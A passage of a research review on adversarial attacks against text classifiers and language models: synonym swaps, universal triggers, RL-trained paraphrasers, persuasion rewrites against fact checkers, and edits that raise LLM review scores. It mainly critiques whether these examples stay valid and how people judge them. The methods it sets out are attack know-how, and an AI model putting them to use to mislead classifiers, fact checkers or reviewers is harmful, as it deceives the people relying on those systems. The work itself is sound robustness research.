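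The quantity of altered training texts may matter more than their quality. Hauser and colleagues skipped the search and, for every training batch, replaced important words with random neighbours whose similarity was above 0.5, favouring the less similar ones. The classifier therefore kept training on new altered texts, many of them presumably poor. TextFooler's success fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. When they also summed the classifier's outputs for eight randomly altered copies of each text, TextFooler's success fell to about 4% on both datasets.

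### Does this make the models robust?

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks do not preserve meaning.

Their estimate starts from the ratings of single replacements. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements scored above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") out of 7. They count an example as valid only if all its replacements pass. If each replacement has a 24% chance of passing, an example is valid 24% of the time with one replacement, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler actually changed gives about 4%.

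The calculation assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But the estimate could also be too low if acceptable replacements cluster in certain texts, because more examples would then consist entirely of acceptable ones. In the extreme case where a text's replacements are either all good or all bad, 24% of examples would be valid, however many words changed. The estimate also concerns meaning, and a text whose meaning changes may still keep its label.

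Strict thresholds reject good examples along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues note that workers accepted many replacements below the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98. In a negative review that says a film "could be a passable date film", TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", which is close enough in this context, and BERT's label flipped to positive. The adjusted attack found no adversarial example for the same review, probably because its thresholds ruled out this replacement.

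Herel and colleagues give a rough idea of the loss. They attacked a RoBERTa classifier on MR and had five readers compare the texts. TextFooler with USE succeeded on 96.4% of reviews, and readers accepted 43 of the 100 examples they checked, which suggests an acceptable example for about 41% of all reviews. Under the adjusted attack, the figure was at most 12%, even with the best of three sentence encoders. The 41% is probably too high, because the readers were told to judge only whether the meanings were similar and to ignore grammar. On Yelp, they accepted only 8 of 100 examples.

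The adjusted attack's low success rates alone do not show that the models are robust. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" became "films". The adjusted attack found an example for about one MR sentence in ten, and it may have missed others because it uses a greedy search.

Synonym replacement is also only one kind of edit, so its low success rates under strict filters can't be generalized to character changes, such as Charmer's, or to whole-sentence rewrites.

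### A different encoder

Herel and colleagues attribute the loss of good examples to the encoder rather than the threshold. Their replacement, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), averages the vectors from seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data for a different task, such as sentiment, emotion or inference. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so it gives them different vectors. SPE gives the pair "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63 instead of 0.90.

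TextFooler succeeded on slightly fewer texts with SPE in place of USE, but readers accepted far more of the examples. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the estimated rate after readers' judgements.

| Dataset | TextFooler with USE | TextFooler with SPE |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4% (41.5%) | 89.0% (61.4%) |
| Yelp | 90.5% (7.2%) | 87.4% (36.7%) |
| Hate speech | 69.1% (27.0%) | 65.6% (45.9%) |
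| Offensive tweets | 75.4% (20.4%) | 68.3% (30.7%) |

Two of SPE's seven classifiers were trained on film-review sentiment and Yelp reviews, so on MR and Yelp the filter partly acts as a second classifier for the same task. This is a sensible way to check whether an edit has kept the label, but it may work less well on tasks that none of the seven covers. Improvements were indeed smaller on offensive tweets. SPE also gives "This movie is so tasty" a similarity of 0.95 to "This movie is so good", so it can't be relied on to reject odd wording.

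### Filters as a reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, built the filters into the training of an attacker. They started with a language model that paraphrases sentences and used reinforcement learning to reward it for lowering a sentiment classifier's confidence in the correct label. A paraphrase earned nothing unless it passed every check:

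- A separate inference model gave less than a 20% probability that it contradicted the original.
- Its sentence vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original's.
- Another model rated it at least 50% likely to be acceptable English.
- Its length was within 30 characters of the original's.
- It did not add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end.

Roth and colleagues arrived at the last two rules by trial and error. Without them, the model learned to cut a review of the film *Safe Conduct* down to its title, or to soften criticism with a stray "nonetheless". During training, the model also added phone numbers and turned "fails to hit" into "fails to fail to hit", but they did not add rules against these changes.

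After training, the model fooled the classifier on 88% of financial news sentences with at least one of 48 paraphrases, up from 11% before training. In a small human check, 59% of its examples kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most successful word-replacement attack under the same constraints and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. The trained model still produces more valid examples overall than the untrained one, because it succeeds on about eight times as many sentences. But about four in ten of its examples lost their label despite passing five filters. Training against a filter rewards the model for changes the filter misses, so a filter that works on ordinary paraphrases can fail on the trained model's.

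### Similarity scores and language models as judges

Some researchers still use similarity scores as evidence that an edit preserves meaning. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited research papers to make language models give them higher review scores. They compared the original and edited text using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of BERT's token vectors. Sentences altered by word replacement scored above 0.98, and the researchers describe such edits as "semantically faithful". But one of their examples changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim.

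BERTScore is nearly always high for a sentence with one changed word, whatever the word. In the same study, pairs of human reviews scored no higher on average when they were about the same paper (0.840) than when they were about different papers (0.847).

A language model can judge meaning more directly. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) altered questions about a passage so that models gave answers unfaithful to it. An altered question counted only if Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that it and the original implied each other. Running this judge on thousands of candidates would have cost too much, so the word-level attacks used cosine similarity during the search and the judge only at the end.

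This arrangement shows how much a cosine filter misses. Sharma and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 for a version of GCG that replaces words in the question. Up to 0.95, the attack appeared to succeed on at least 92% of questions, but after the judge's check the rate was never above 16%. At 0.99, the check lowered the rate from 80% to 20% on Gemma 3 1B and from 83% to 17% on Llama 3.2 1B, so the judge rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes even at the strictest threshold. The percentages seem to come from only 12 to 15 questions per model, so the differences between thresholds mean little, but the rejection rate was high at every threshold.

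The same check allows a fairer comparison of word replacement with rewriting. On Llama 3.1 8B and passages containing deliberately false information, synonym replacement succeeded on 11% of the questions the model had first answered faithfully, GCG on 24%, and rewriting by a language model on 61%. On company filings, the figures were 0%, 5% and 34%, so a model that withstands synonym replacement under a strict filter can evidently still fail on rewritten questions. Rewriting also worked on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with success rates of 70% on the false passages and 25% on the filings.

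The judge also makes mistakes. One published attack changed a question about the "total number of shares" into one about the "total number per share", and the model replied that it could not answer, which seems reasonable. Another added the condition "and belong to the same industry" to a question about companies that compete with Hercules Capital.

Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples. They measured agreement on equivalence with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. One person's agreement with the judge was 0.68 and the other's was 0.64. The two people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the judge, at 0.63.

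## When a trigger changes the correct answer

Adding text to an input can change its correct label, just as swapping synonyms can, because the label applies to the whole text and not only to the original words. If the model's answer changes to match the new label, it is correct but gets counted as an error. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) describes this problem in fact checking. Putting "none" in front of a claim that the evidence supports can produce a claim that the evidence refutes.

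### Three kinds of trigger

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) gives an SNLI example whose premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor. Adding the trigger "nobody" changes the hypothesis to "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside", but the official label is still entailment. The new hypothesis is ungrammatical, so it has no settled meaning. A reader who ignores "nobody" will answer entailment, while one who reads the hypothesis as a garbled "nobody makes a purchase" will answer contradiction. Wallace and colleagues kept the original labels and did not ask readers for new ones.

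The trigger "championship" isn't a negation, but it sharply lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by making the network answer neutral. It may still change the correct label, because it can be read as an added detail. Everything in the hypothesis of an entailment pair has to follow from the premise, and a caption about a street vendor doesn't mention a championship, so neutral is right if the word counts as part of the statement. Two other top triggers for entailment pairs, "sad" and "scared", are even easier to read as added details, and each made the network answer neutral on 94% of the pairs.

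The film-review trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is nonsense and expresses no opinion, so a review that calls a film "thoroughly delightful" is still positive with these words in front. The examples are therefore valid, though unnatural. Their validity depends on the list of sentiment words that Wallace and colleagues excluded from the search, and such lists have gaps. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) also excluded sentiment words, but their rerun of the original search still produced "vividly riveting soar" as a trigger to put in front of negative reviews.

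The SQuAD triggers are less likely to change the correct answer. In one example, the question is why Tesla walked, and the paragraph gives exercise as the reason. The trigger adds "because to kill american people", which has no subject and does not mention Tesla. The original answer remains in the paragraph and is still correct. At worst, a reader might wonder whether the paragraph gives a second reason.

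### Why entailment pairs are the most exposed

Adding a statement to a hypothesis affects the three SNLI labels differently. If a premise contradicts "a man is asleep", it also contradicts "a man is asleep and he was jailed". But a premise that entails "a man is running" does not entail "a man is running and he was jailed". A perfect reader who took the added words seriously would therefore change many entailment answers and few contradiction answers.

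Trigger results show the same pattern, which Wallace and colleagues attributed to models' reliance on shared words. Verma and Agarwal's control experiment suggests that changes in the correct label may also contribute. They tested ELECTRA, a model related to BERT, with triggers made for an older network and with random words from SNLI.

| Correct label | Accuracy, no added word | Random word | Trigger |
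|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Random words substantially reduced accuracy only on entailment pairs. Most of the changed answers became neutral, which is correct if the added word counts as an unsupported detail. Triggers did far more damage than random words, so changes in the correct label probably don't explain all of that damage. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradiction pairs are resilient because they already contain more words typical of their label. Both explanations could be true.

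### Negations in fact checking

Atanasova and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa classifier that uses evidence to label FEVER claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They used Wallace and colleagues' search to find single words to put in front of claims, searching separately for each of the six possible label changes. They then repeated the searches with an extra term that rewards unchanged meaning. The table gives F1, here a score for correct labels from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten best triggers.

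| Intended change | No trigger | Ordinary search | With the meaning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supported → not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Refuted → not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| Not enough information → refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| Not enough information → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

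The ordinary search had a large effect in only one direction, from supported to refuted. Among the three best triggers for each direction, 18 in all, Atanasova and colleagues found eight negations, such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". They suspect that these triggers work partly by reversing the claim.

The count of eight probably understates the problem. It leaves out "only", the most damaging word, which lowered F1 on supported claims to 0.014. Cyprus is a major tourist destination, but "only Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is false. The three best triggers for making refuted claims look supported were "some", "Sometimes" and "Some", which might make a false claim true because they can weaken it.

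*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), nevertheless describes these triggers as keeping claims grammatical and coherent. It calls them particularly effective at changing verdicts from supported to refuted, which is where they most clearly reverse a claim's meaning.

### Rewarding unchanged meaning

The extra term comes from a second model, which rates the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. The search now looks for the word *w* with the lowest value of

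(*e*(*w*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g* + (*o*(*w*) − *o*(*a*)) · *h*

The first half is HotFlip's estimate of the change in the fact checker's loss for the target label, where *a* is the current trigger. In the second half, *o* is a word's embedding in the similarity model, and *h* is the gradient of that model's loss when the desired similarity between the claim with and without the trigger is 5, the top score. A word scores well if it pushes the fact checker towards the wrong label while keeping the similarity between the two versions of the claim high.

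Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses to a range of 0 to 1 and weighted them 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token. The invented losses below show how the weighting works.

| Word | Fact checker's loss for "refuted" | Similarity loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| never | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| every | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
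| about | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The extra term moves "nothing" from joint first place to third, but "never" still ranks first because its similarity loss is slightly lower. Similarly, in the experiment, Atanasova and colleagues report that only one of the 18 top triggers was now a negation (their appendix says two, perhaps counting "didn", a fragment of "didn't"). But "never" was the best trigger for turning supported claims into refuted ones, with an F1 of 0.048, nearly as damaging as "nobody" at 0.036.

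The average of 0.702 hides a large gap between "never" and the other triggers. If it covers ten triggers, the other nine average about 0.77. Much of the original fall to 0.060 seems to have come from words that change what the claim says, and the search found few strong replacements for them.

Like the similarity filters for synonym swaps, the term is an imperfect safeguard. The similarity model gave claims with "only" in front an average score of 4.63 and claims with "her" in front an average of 4.51. It therefore rated "her" as the bigger change, even though "her" hardly changes what a claim asserts and barely affected the fact checker.

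### Writing a claim around the trigger

A single word added to the front of a claim still reads like a mistake, so Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write new claims that contain the triggers. They first trained it on FEVER examples, each made up of five words, a piece of evidence and the real claim. One of the five words came from the claim, and they picked the other four at random. This taught GPT-2 to choose a word that fits and build a claim around it.

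The attack on the fact checker used GPT-2 to generate claims from five triggers and a piece of evidence. A program kept only claims that contained a trigger and that a separate inference model gave the intended label. That model was trained on SNLI, so it may also have been easily misled by words such as "nobody".

Two annotators rated the quality of 156 claims generated with triggers from each search on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for triggers from the ordinary search and 4.63 for those found with the meaning term. The fact checker's F1 was 0.534 on the first set and 0.635 on the second, compared with 0.866 on the original FEVER claims.

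The claims read well, but their labels were unreliable. The intended labels had an F1 of only 0.57 for the first set and 0.61 for the second when measured against the annotators' labels. Each set was meant to contain 52 claims per label, but the first ended up with 39 supported claims, 32 refuted claims and 85 without enough information to judge. These uneven counts suggest that the researchers scored the fact checker against the annotators' labels, which is the right choice. But it means the evaluation depended on human labels, even though the paper describes the method as fully automatic.

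The annotators also often disagreed on labels. Their agreement was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third annotator settled the disputes. One published claim, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", counts as refuted by evidence that Uganda is in that region. The claim's meaning is unclear, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence refutes it.

The experiment also had no control group of GPT-2 claims written around ordinary words. The fact checker may have done poorly on GPT-2's claims in general, with or without a trigger.

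### Making the label part of the score

A competition's scoring rule can give attackers a reason to keep labels correct. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) describes such a rule for a shared task in which teams submitted claims designed to fool fact-checking systems. The rule multiplied the systems' average error rate on a team's accepted claims by the share of the team's claims that were accepted. If the systems got 80% of the accepted claims wrong but half of the team's submissions were rejected as ungrammatical or mislabelled, the team would score 40%. According to *DeSePtion* (2020), which describes one team's entry, annotators for the shared task checked the labels.

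Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, checked labels before measuring an attack. They used a small language model to rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, vague wording and appeals to fear. They did not filter the rewrites by similarity because doing so rejects valid examples. For example, the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" had a BERTScore similarity of only 0.45 but was still false, like the original claim.

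An annotator used the evidence to label 30 rewrites per technique, without seeing the original claims. Rewrites that appealed to fear kept the original claim's label in only 7% of cases. Leite and colleagues dropped eight techniques that kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among rewrites using the other 15 techniques, 90.2% kept the label, 1.6% had the opposite label, and 8.2% could no longer be verified.

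On FEVER, a RoBERTa fact checker with access to the evidence correctly classified 94.3% of the original claims and 76.4% of the rewrites. If the sample is representative, rewrites that changed the correct label explain at most about 10 points of this 18-point drop, so the rewrites also caused some real errors.

When the attacker could pick the most damaging of a claim's 15 rewrites, accuracy fell to 16.4%. This result is harder to trust because the attacker may be picking rewrites whose correct label has changed. If each rewrite independently had a 9.8% chance of such a change, 79% of claims would have at least one affected rewrite. Checking the labels of the selected rewrites would show how much of the drop comes from model errors.

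### Triggers that read like English

Song and colleagues tried to make the trigger itself readable. Instead of searching over words, they searched over the inputs of a text generator, an autoencoder trained on a large collection of ordinary English. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. Their attack works as follows:

1. It draws random numbers and generates a phrase from them.
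2. It puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts and computes how a change in each number would affect the classifier's loss.
3. It moves the numbers in the direction that raises the loss. If they end up too far from their starting values, it pulls them back, because distant values produce garbled text.
4. It repeats this 1,000 times from each of 256 random starts, then ranks the resulting phrases by accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss, where a lower total is better.

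GPT-2's loss is lower for more predictable text. For positive film reviews, the chosen phrase was much more predictable than the most damaging one and almost as effective. The most damaging phrase lowered accuracy to 26.8% and had a GPT-2 loss of 8.80, for a total of 0.71. The chosen phrase lowered accuracy to 27.0% and had a loss of 6.85, for a total of 0.61.

The readable triggers were still weaker than those from the original search. The table compares the two on SST, with sentiment words excluded.

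| Reviews | Words added | No trigger | Readable trigger | Original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 89.0% | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Positive | 8 | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative | 3 | 82.6% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Negative | 8 | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The three-word trigger for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", and the eight-word trigger for positive ones was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Neither is about a film, so the original labels should still be correct.

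Online workers who compared readable triggers with the original kind judged the readable ones more natural 78% of the time, and 61% of the time when the triggers were attached to real texts. When workers saw one text at a time, they judged 44% of texts with readable triggers natural, compared with 23% of texts with the original kind and 83% of unaltered texts. Workers were not asked what the correct label was.

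Whether a trigger changes the correct answer matters most on SNLI, and readable triggers make the problem worse. The trigger "he was jailed" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%, and "a man stabbed his son" lowered it to 0.03%. Both are clear statements that the premise is unlikely to support, so a careful reader would often stop answering entailment too. Song and colleagues also tried 256 random phrases from the generator without gradient search, and the best one also reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On contradiction pairs, eight added words lowered accuracy less, from 79.8% to 26.8%, but this drop is better evidence of error because an added statement rarely removes a contradiction.

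The readable triggers of Arockiaraj and colleagues have a similar problem on film reviews. Triggers such as "wondrously radiant vitality" cut accuracy on negative reviews to 12%, and triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut it to 4% on positive ones. A review that opens with such an insult and then praises the film is mixed at best. No readers checked the labels, so the 4% doesn't measure how often the classifier was wrong.

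### Probes and test items

Wallace and colleagues also use triggers to analyse what models have learned. A doubtful label does less harm here than in measuring accuracy, where each test item needs a correct answer that people can agree on. A diagnostic probe, an input that helps to explain a model's behaviour, doesn't need an agreed answer, but the model's response to it has to distinguish between possible explanations.

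By this standard, "nobody" is a poor probe as well as a poor test item, because a network that understands negation would also change its answer. "Cats" is a better probe. In Verma and Agarwal's data, 96% of the examples containing it are contradictions. When the researchers put it in front of a neutral hypothesis about a person kicking, ELECTRA predicted contradiction, although nothing in the premise conflicts with the word.

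"Championship" can also be a useful probe if we compare it with other words. A reader who treats it as an unsupported detail should treat most other unrelated nouns the same way. If "championship" changes a model's predictions much more than those nouns do, the effect depends on something the model has learned about that word, which would be evidence of a shortcut whichever label is correct.

The defence does not justify comparing models by their accuracy under attack. If "nobody" turns entailment into contradiction, a model that handles negation correctly will score lower than one that ignores the word.

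Training on examples with their old labels can be a mistake when the trigger changes the correct answer. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of them with triggers. Accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, while accuracy on ordinary entailment pairs fell only from 90.2% to 88.9%. They conclude that the model unlearned false associations. That is reasonable for "cats", but the same training teaches the model to ignore "nobody" at the start of a sentence. They did not separately test ordinary sentences that begin with "nobody", where ignoring the word would be a serious mistake.

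Some additions work as both probes and test items. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), researchers attacked a model that answers questions by choosing operations such as "last" and "min". They wrote phrases containing words they had found to influence this choice, and checked by hand that the phrases added no content to the question. Four such phrases together lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made from words with little influence lowered it only to 27.1%.

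Maths problems also make the correct answer easier to check. When Rajeev and colleagues reviewed the automatically altered problems that had misled DeepSeek R1, only 60% still had their original meaning, and the model had made a real error on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were invalid. They then selected the remark about cats as a universal trigger. It doesn't change the correct answer, because how long cats sleep has no bearing on the probability of ten heads in twelve coin flips.

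## How people judge the generated examples

Readers' judgments of validity and naturalness vary widely with how researchers ask the question. For one attack, TextFooler, the share of reviews that readers judged to have kept their original sentiment ranges from 37% to 93% across five studies.

### Character edits and word edits from the same score

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character edits on 600 AG News items, 150 per topic, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They altered half the items until the classifier got them wrong, then had at least three online workers sort each item into a topic. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

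The workers mislabelled one altered item in seven, but they also mislabelled one untouched item in eight, perhaps because a story about a software company's profits could count as either Business or Science/Technology. The difference of 1.78 points is therefore a better estimate of how often HotFlip's edits changed the correct label. The estimate is rough, because the two halves contained different stories and chance alone could produce a gap of a few points. The results make it unlikely that the edits changed many labels, but they don't rule out a small number. The study also didn't measure whether the texts looked altered, as "a mooP of optimism" clearly does.

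Word edits chosen by the same kind of score fared worse. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared a word-level HotFlip with TextFooler and their own text generator on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. They tuned the attacks to lower the classifier's accuracy by similar amounts, then had crowdworkers judge 50 successful examples per attack at each of two accuracy levels. HotFlip's examples ranked last both for naturalness and as paraphrases of the originals.

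In one example, "hard to deal with" became "ginko to deal with". The original HotFlip paper's constraints on word replacement would probably have blocked this swap, so the comparison is harsh on HotFlip. Still, it shows why changing letters is safer than changing words. A reader can recover "mood" from "mooP" but not "hard" from "ginko".

### Nine word attacks and 378 readers

In the largest of these studies by number of participants, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. They recruited 378 adults, about half through LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through a paid online panel. Each participant first saw ten texts of up to 50 words, one at a time. Five were originals and five were altered versions of other texts. For each text, they chose "positive" or "negative"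 and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Readers chose the original label | Readers judged the text computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
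| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

IGA and FGA are later versions of the genetic attack, PSO is the particle swarm search, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its paper's first author. For the four attacks at the top, the labels did not differ significantly from those for the originals, although IGA's figure comes from only 88 judgements. TextFooler, IGA and FGA limit replacements by the distance between word embeddings. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take replacements from a masked language model's suggestions, which can mean the opposite of the original word.

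In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The researchers emphasise the 28% figure and take it as a sign that the attacks changed how people understood the texts.

Those 17 points don't translate directly into a share of invalid examples, because participants had to choose one of two labels even if a text made no sense to them. Two extreme cases give an idea of the range:

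- Suppose every altered text still had a clear sentiment, and readers misjudged 11% of them, as they did with the originals. Then the attacks must have reversed the sentiment of (88.8 − 71.9) / (88.8 − 11.2), or about 22% of the texts.
- Suppose instead that the attacks reversed nothing but garbled some texts so badly that readers guessed. Then they must have garbled (88.8 − 71.9) / (88.8 − 50), or about 44%.

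For BAE and CLARE, the same calculations give 43% and 86%. A "cannot tell" option, which Xu and colleagues offered their crowdworkers, would help separate the two cases. In a small check of an early version of their generator, two annotators found the original sentiment in 12% of the examples and the opposite in 8%, and could not judge the remaining 80%, so garbling can evidently be a bigger problem than reversed sentiment.

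The sample also contained more heavily edited texts than an attack would normally produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included edits of all sizes up to 40% of the words, and their counts imply that 63% of the judgements in this part were of texts with more than 20% of the words changed. In the original tests on BERT, TextFooler changed 6% to 17% of the words in reviews, depending on the dataset. The size of the edit had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the original label. Larger edits did make readers more suspicious, which gives FGA and IGA an advantage in the last column because neither changes more than 20% of the words.

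### What gives an altered text away

Readers suspected 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. Their accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of text, was 69% overall and 70% for TextFooler alone. Morris and colleagues' ten readers reached 69% on TextFooler's film reviews, so the studies agree well on naturalness, though they disagree on other points.

In a second part of the questionnaire, participants learned how many words a program had changed and had to pick them out. They found 52% of the changed words. Guessing would find 25% in a text with a quarter of its words changed, so readers did better than chance.

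Participants were most suspicious of unclear texts. They thought a computer had altered 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear", not far above the 21% for originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report two odd findings about grammar. Readers were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammar errors, and they saw fewer errors as more words changed, whereas the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. The study concludes that people and grammar checkers identify errors differently. A simpler explanation is that the analysis may have counted "yes" as an error, although the question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. Correcting that mistake would reverse both findings, and they would then make sense. The mistake would also explain why CLARE's texts appeared to have the most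 errors when readers judged them on their own, but the fewest new errors when readers compared them with the originals.

### How AdvGLUE arrived at "around 90%"

Several of the same attacks went into AdvGLUE, a test set of adversarial examples for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built most of it in four steps:

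1. They ran eight automatic attacks on three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Five of the attacks change words or letters, and three change the structure of sentences.
2. They kept an example made for one model only if it also fooled the other two.
3. They discarded examples from word-level attacks with more than 15% of the words changed. From the sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original.
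4. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. It stayed only if at least four agreed and the majority's label matched the original.

Roughly 90% of the generated examples failed at some filtering step. The abstract describes these as examples that change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but the body of the paper explains that the transfer and edit filters removed 60% to 80% of examples before any person saw them. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa fails the transfer filter, the second step, even though it may be valid.

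An appendix gives the share of examples removed at each step for the five word-level attacks, which can be used to calculate how often crowdworkers rejected the examples they saw. On SST-2, the two-label sentiment task, 61.5% of successful examples failed to transfer and 16.0% exceeded the edit limit. Crowdworkers saw the remaining 22.5% and rejected 53% of them, or 12.0% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for every task. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing.

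| Task | Lost to automatic filters | Rejected by people, of those they saw | No agreement among four | Agreement on a different label | Rejected by people, typos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78% | 53% | 36% | 18% | 22% |
| MultiNLI | 81% | 71% | 45% | 26% | 35% |
| RTE | 77% | 58% | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| QNLI | 82% | 70% | 52% | 18% | 54% |
| QQP | 85% | 68% | 37% | 31% | 45% |

Crowdworkers rejected 53% to 71% of the examples, which is a poor result for the attacks. In most of these cases, they didn't agree enough on any label. They agreed on a different label for only 18% to 31% of all the examples they saw.

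These shares may not hold for the attacks' unfiltered output. The transfer filter probably raises the share of invalid examples, because if an edit changes the correct answer, good models should all change theirs, and the example then counts as a success against all three. The edit limit lowers that share by removing the most heavily altered texts.

The four-of-five rule would also reject some unaltered texts. In a separate test on such texts, individual crowdworkers chose the right label 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task. If five such workers made mistakes independently, the rule would reject between 9% and 25% of unaltered texts. Wang and colleagues do not report putting unaltered texts through the full procedure, so the rejection rates have no proper baseline.

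The typos came from TextBugger, an attack that splits words with a space, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard. On every task, people rejected fewer of its examples than the average for word-level attacks, and they agreed on a different label for at most 17% of them. In the HotFlip study, too, misspelt words hardly affected the readers' labels. Wang and colleagues did not measure naturalness, however, and edits such as "hu ge" and "bybble" are easy to see.

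Examples can pass human evaluation partly because readers interpret them charitably. PSO replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have "influenced your life the most". The crowdworkers still judged it equivalent to a question about influence, presumably because they guessed what the writer had meant.

### Model scores on AdvGLUE

The finished test set has 4,978 items. About a third were exempt from the review, either because they came from existing human-written sets or because they added distractions that Wang and colleagues considered harmless, such as random web addresses. The table shows how models scored in 2021. The last two columns cover AdvGLUE's typos and its selection from ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool a model.

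| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typos | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 22.8 |

AdvGLUE keeps only the examples that all three attacked models misclassified, two versions of RoBERTa and one of BERT. BERT's typo score of 32 therefore does not mean that it fails on 68% of misspelt texts, and the selection explains how it could score below random guessing. ELECTRA was not used to select the examples, so its result is more informative, and it still scored lower than RoBERTa.

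Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 76.7 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 50.3 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, both dated February 2026. The Llama model scored lower than DeBERTa did in 2021. Both underlying models are small and date from 2024, so these scores are little evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform. Part of AdvGLUE has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen some of it in training.

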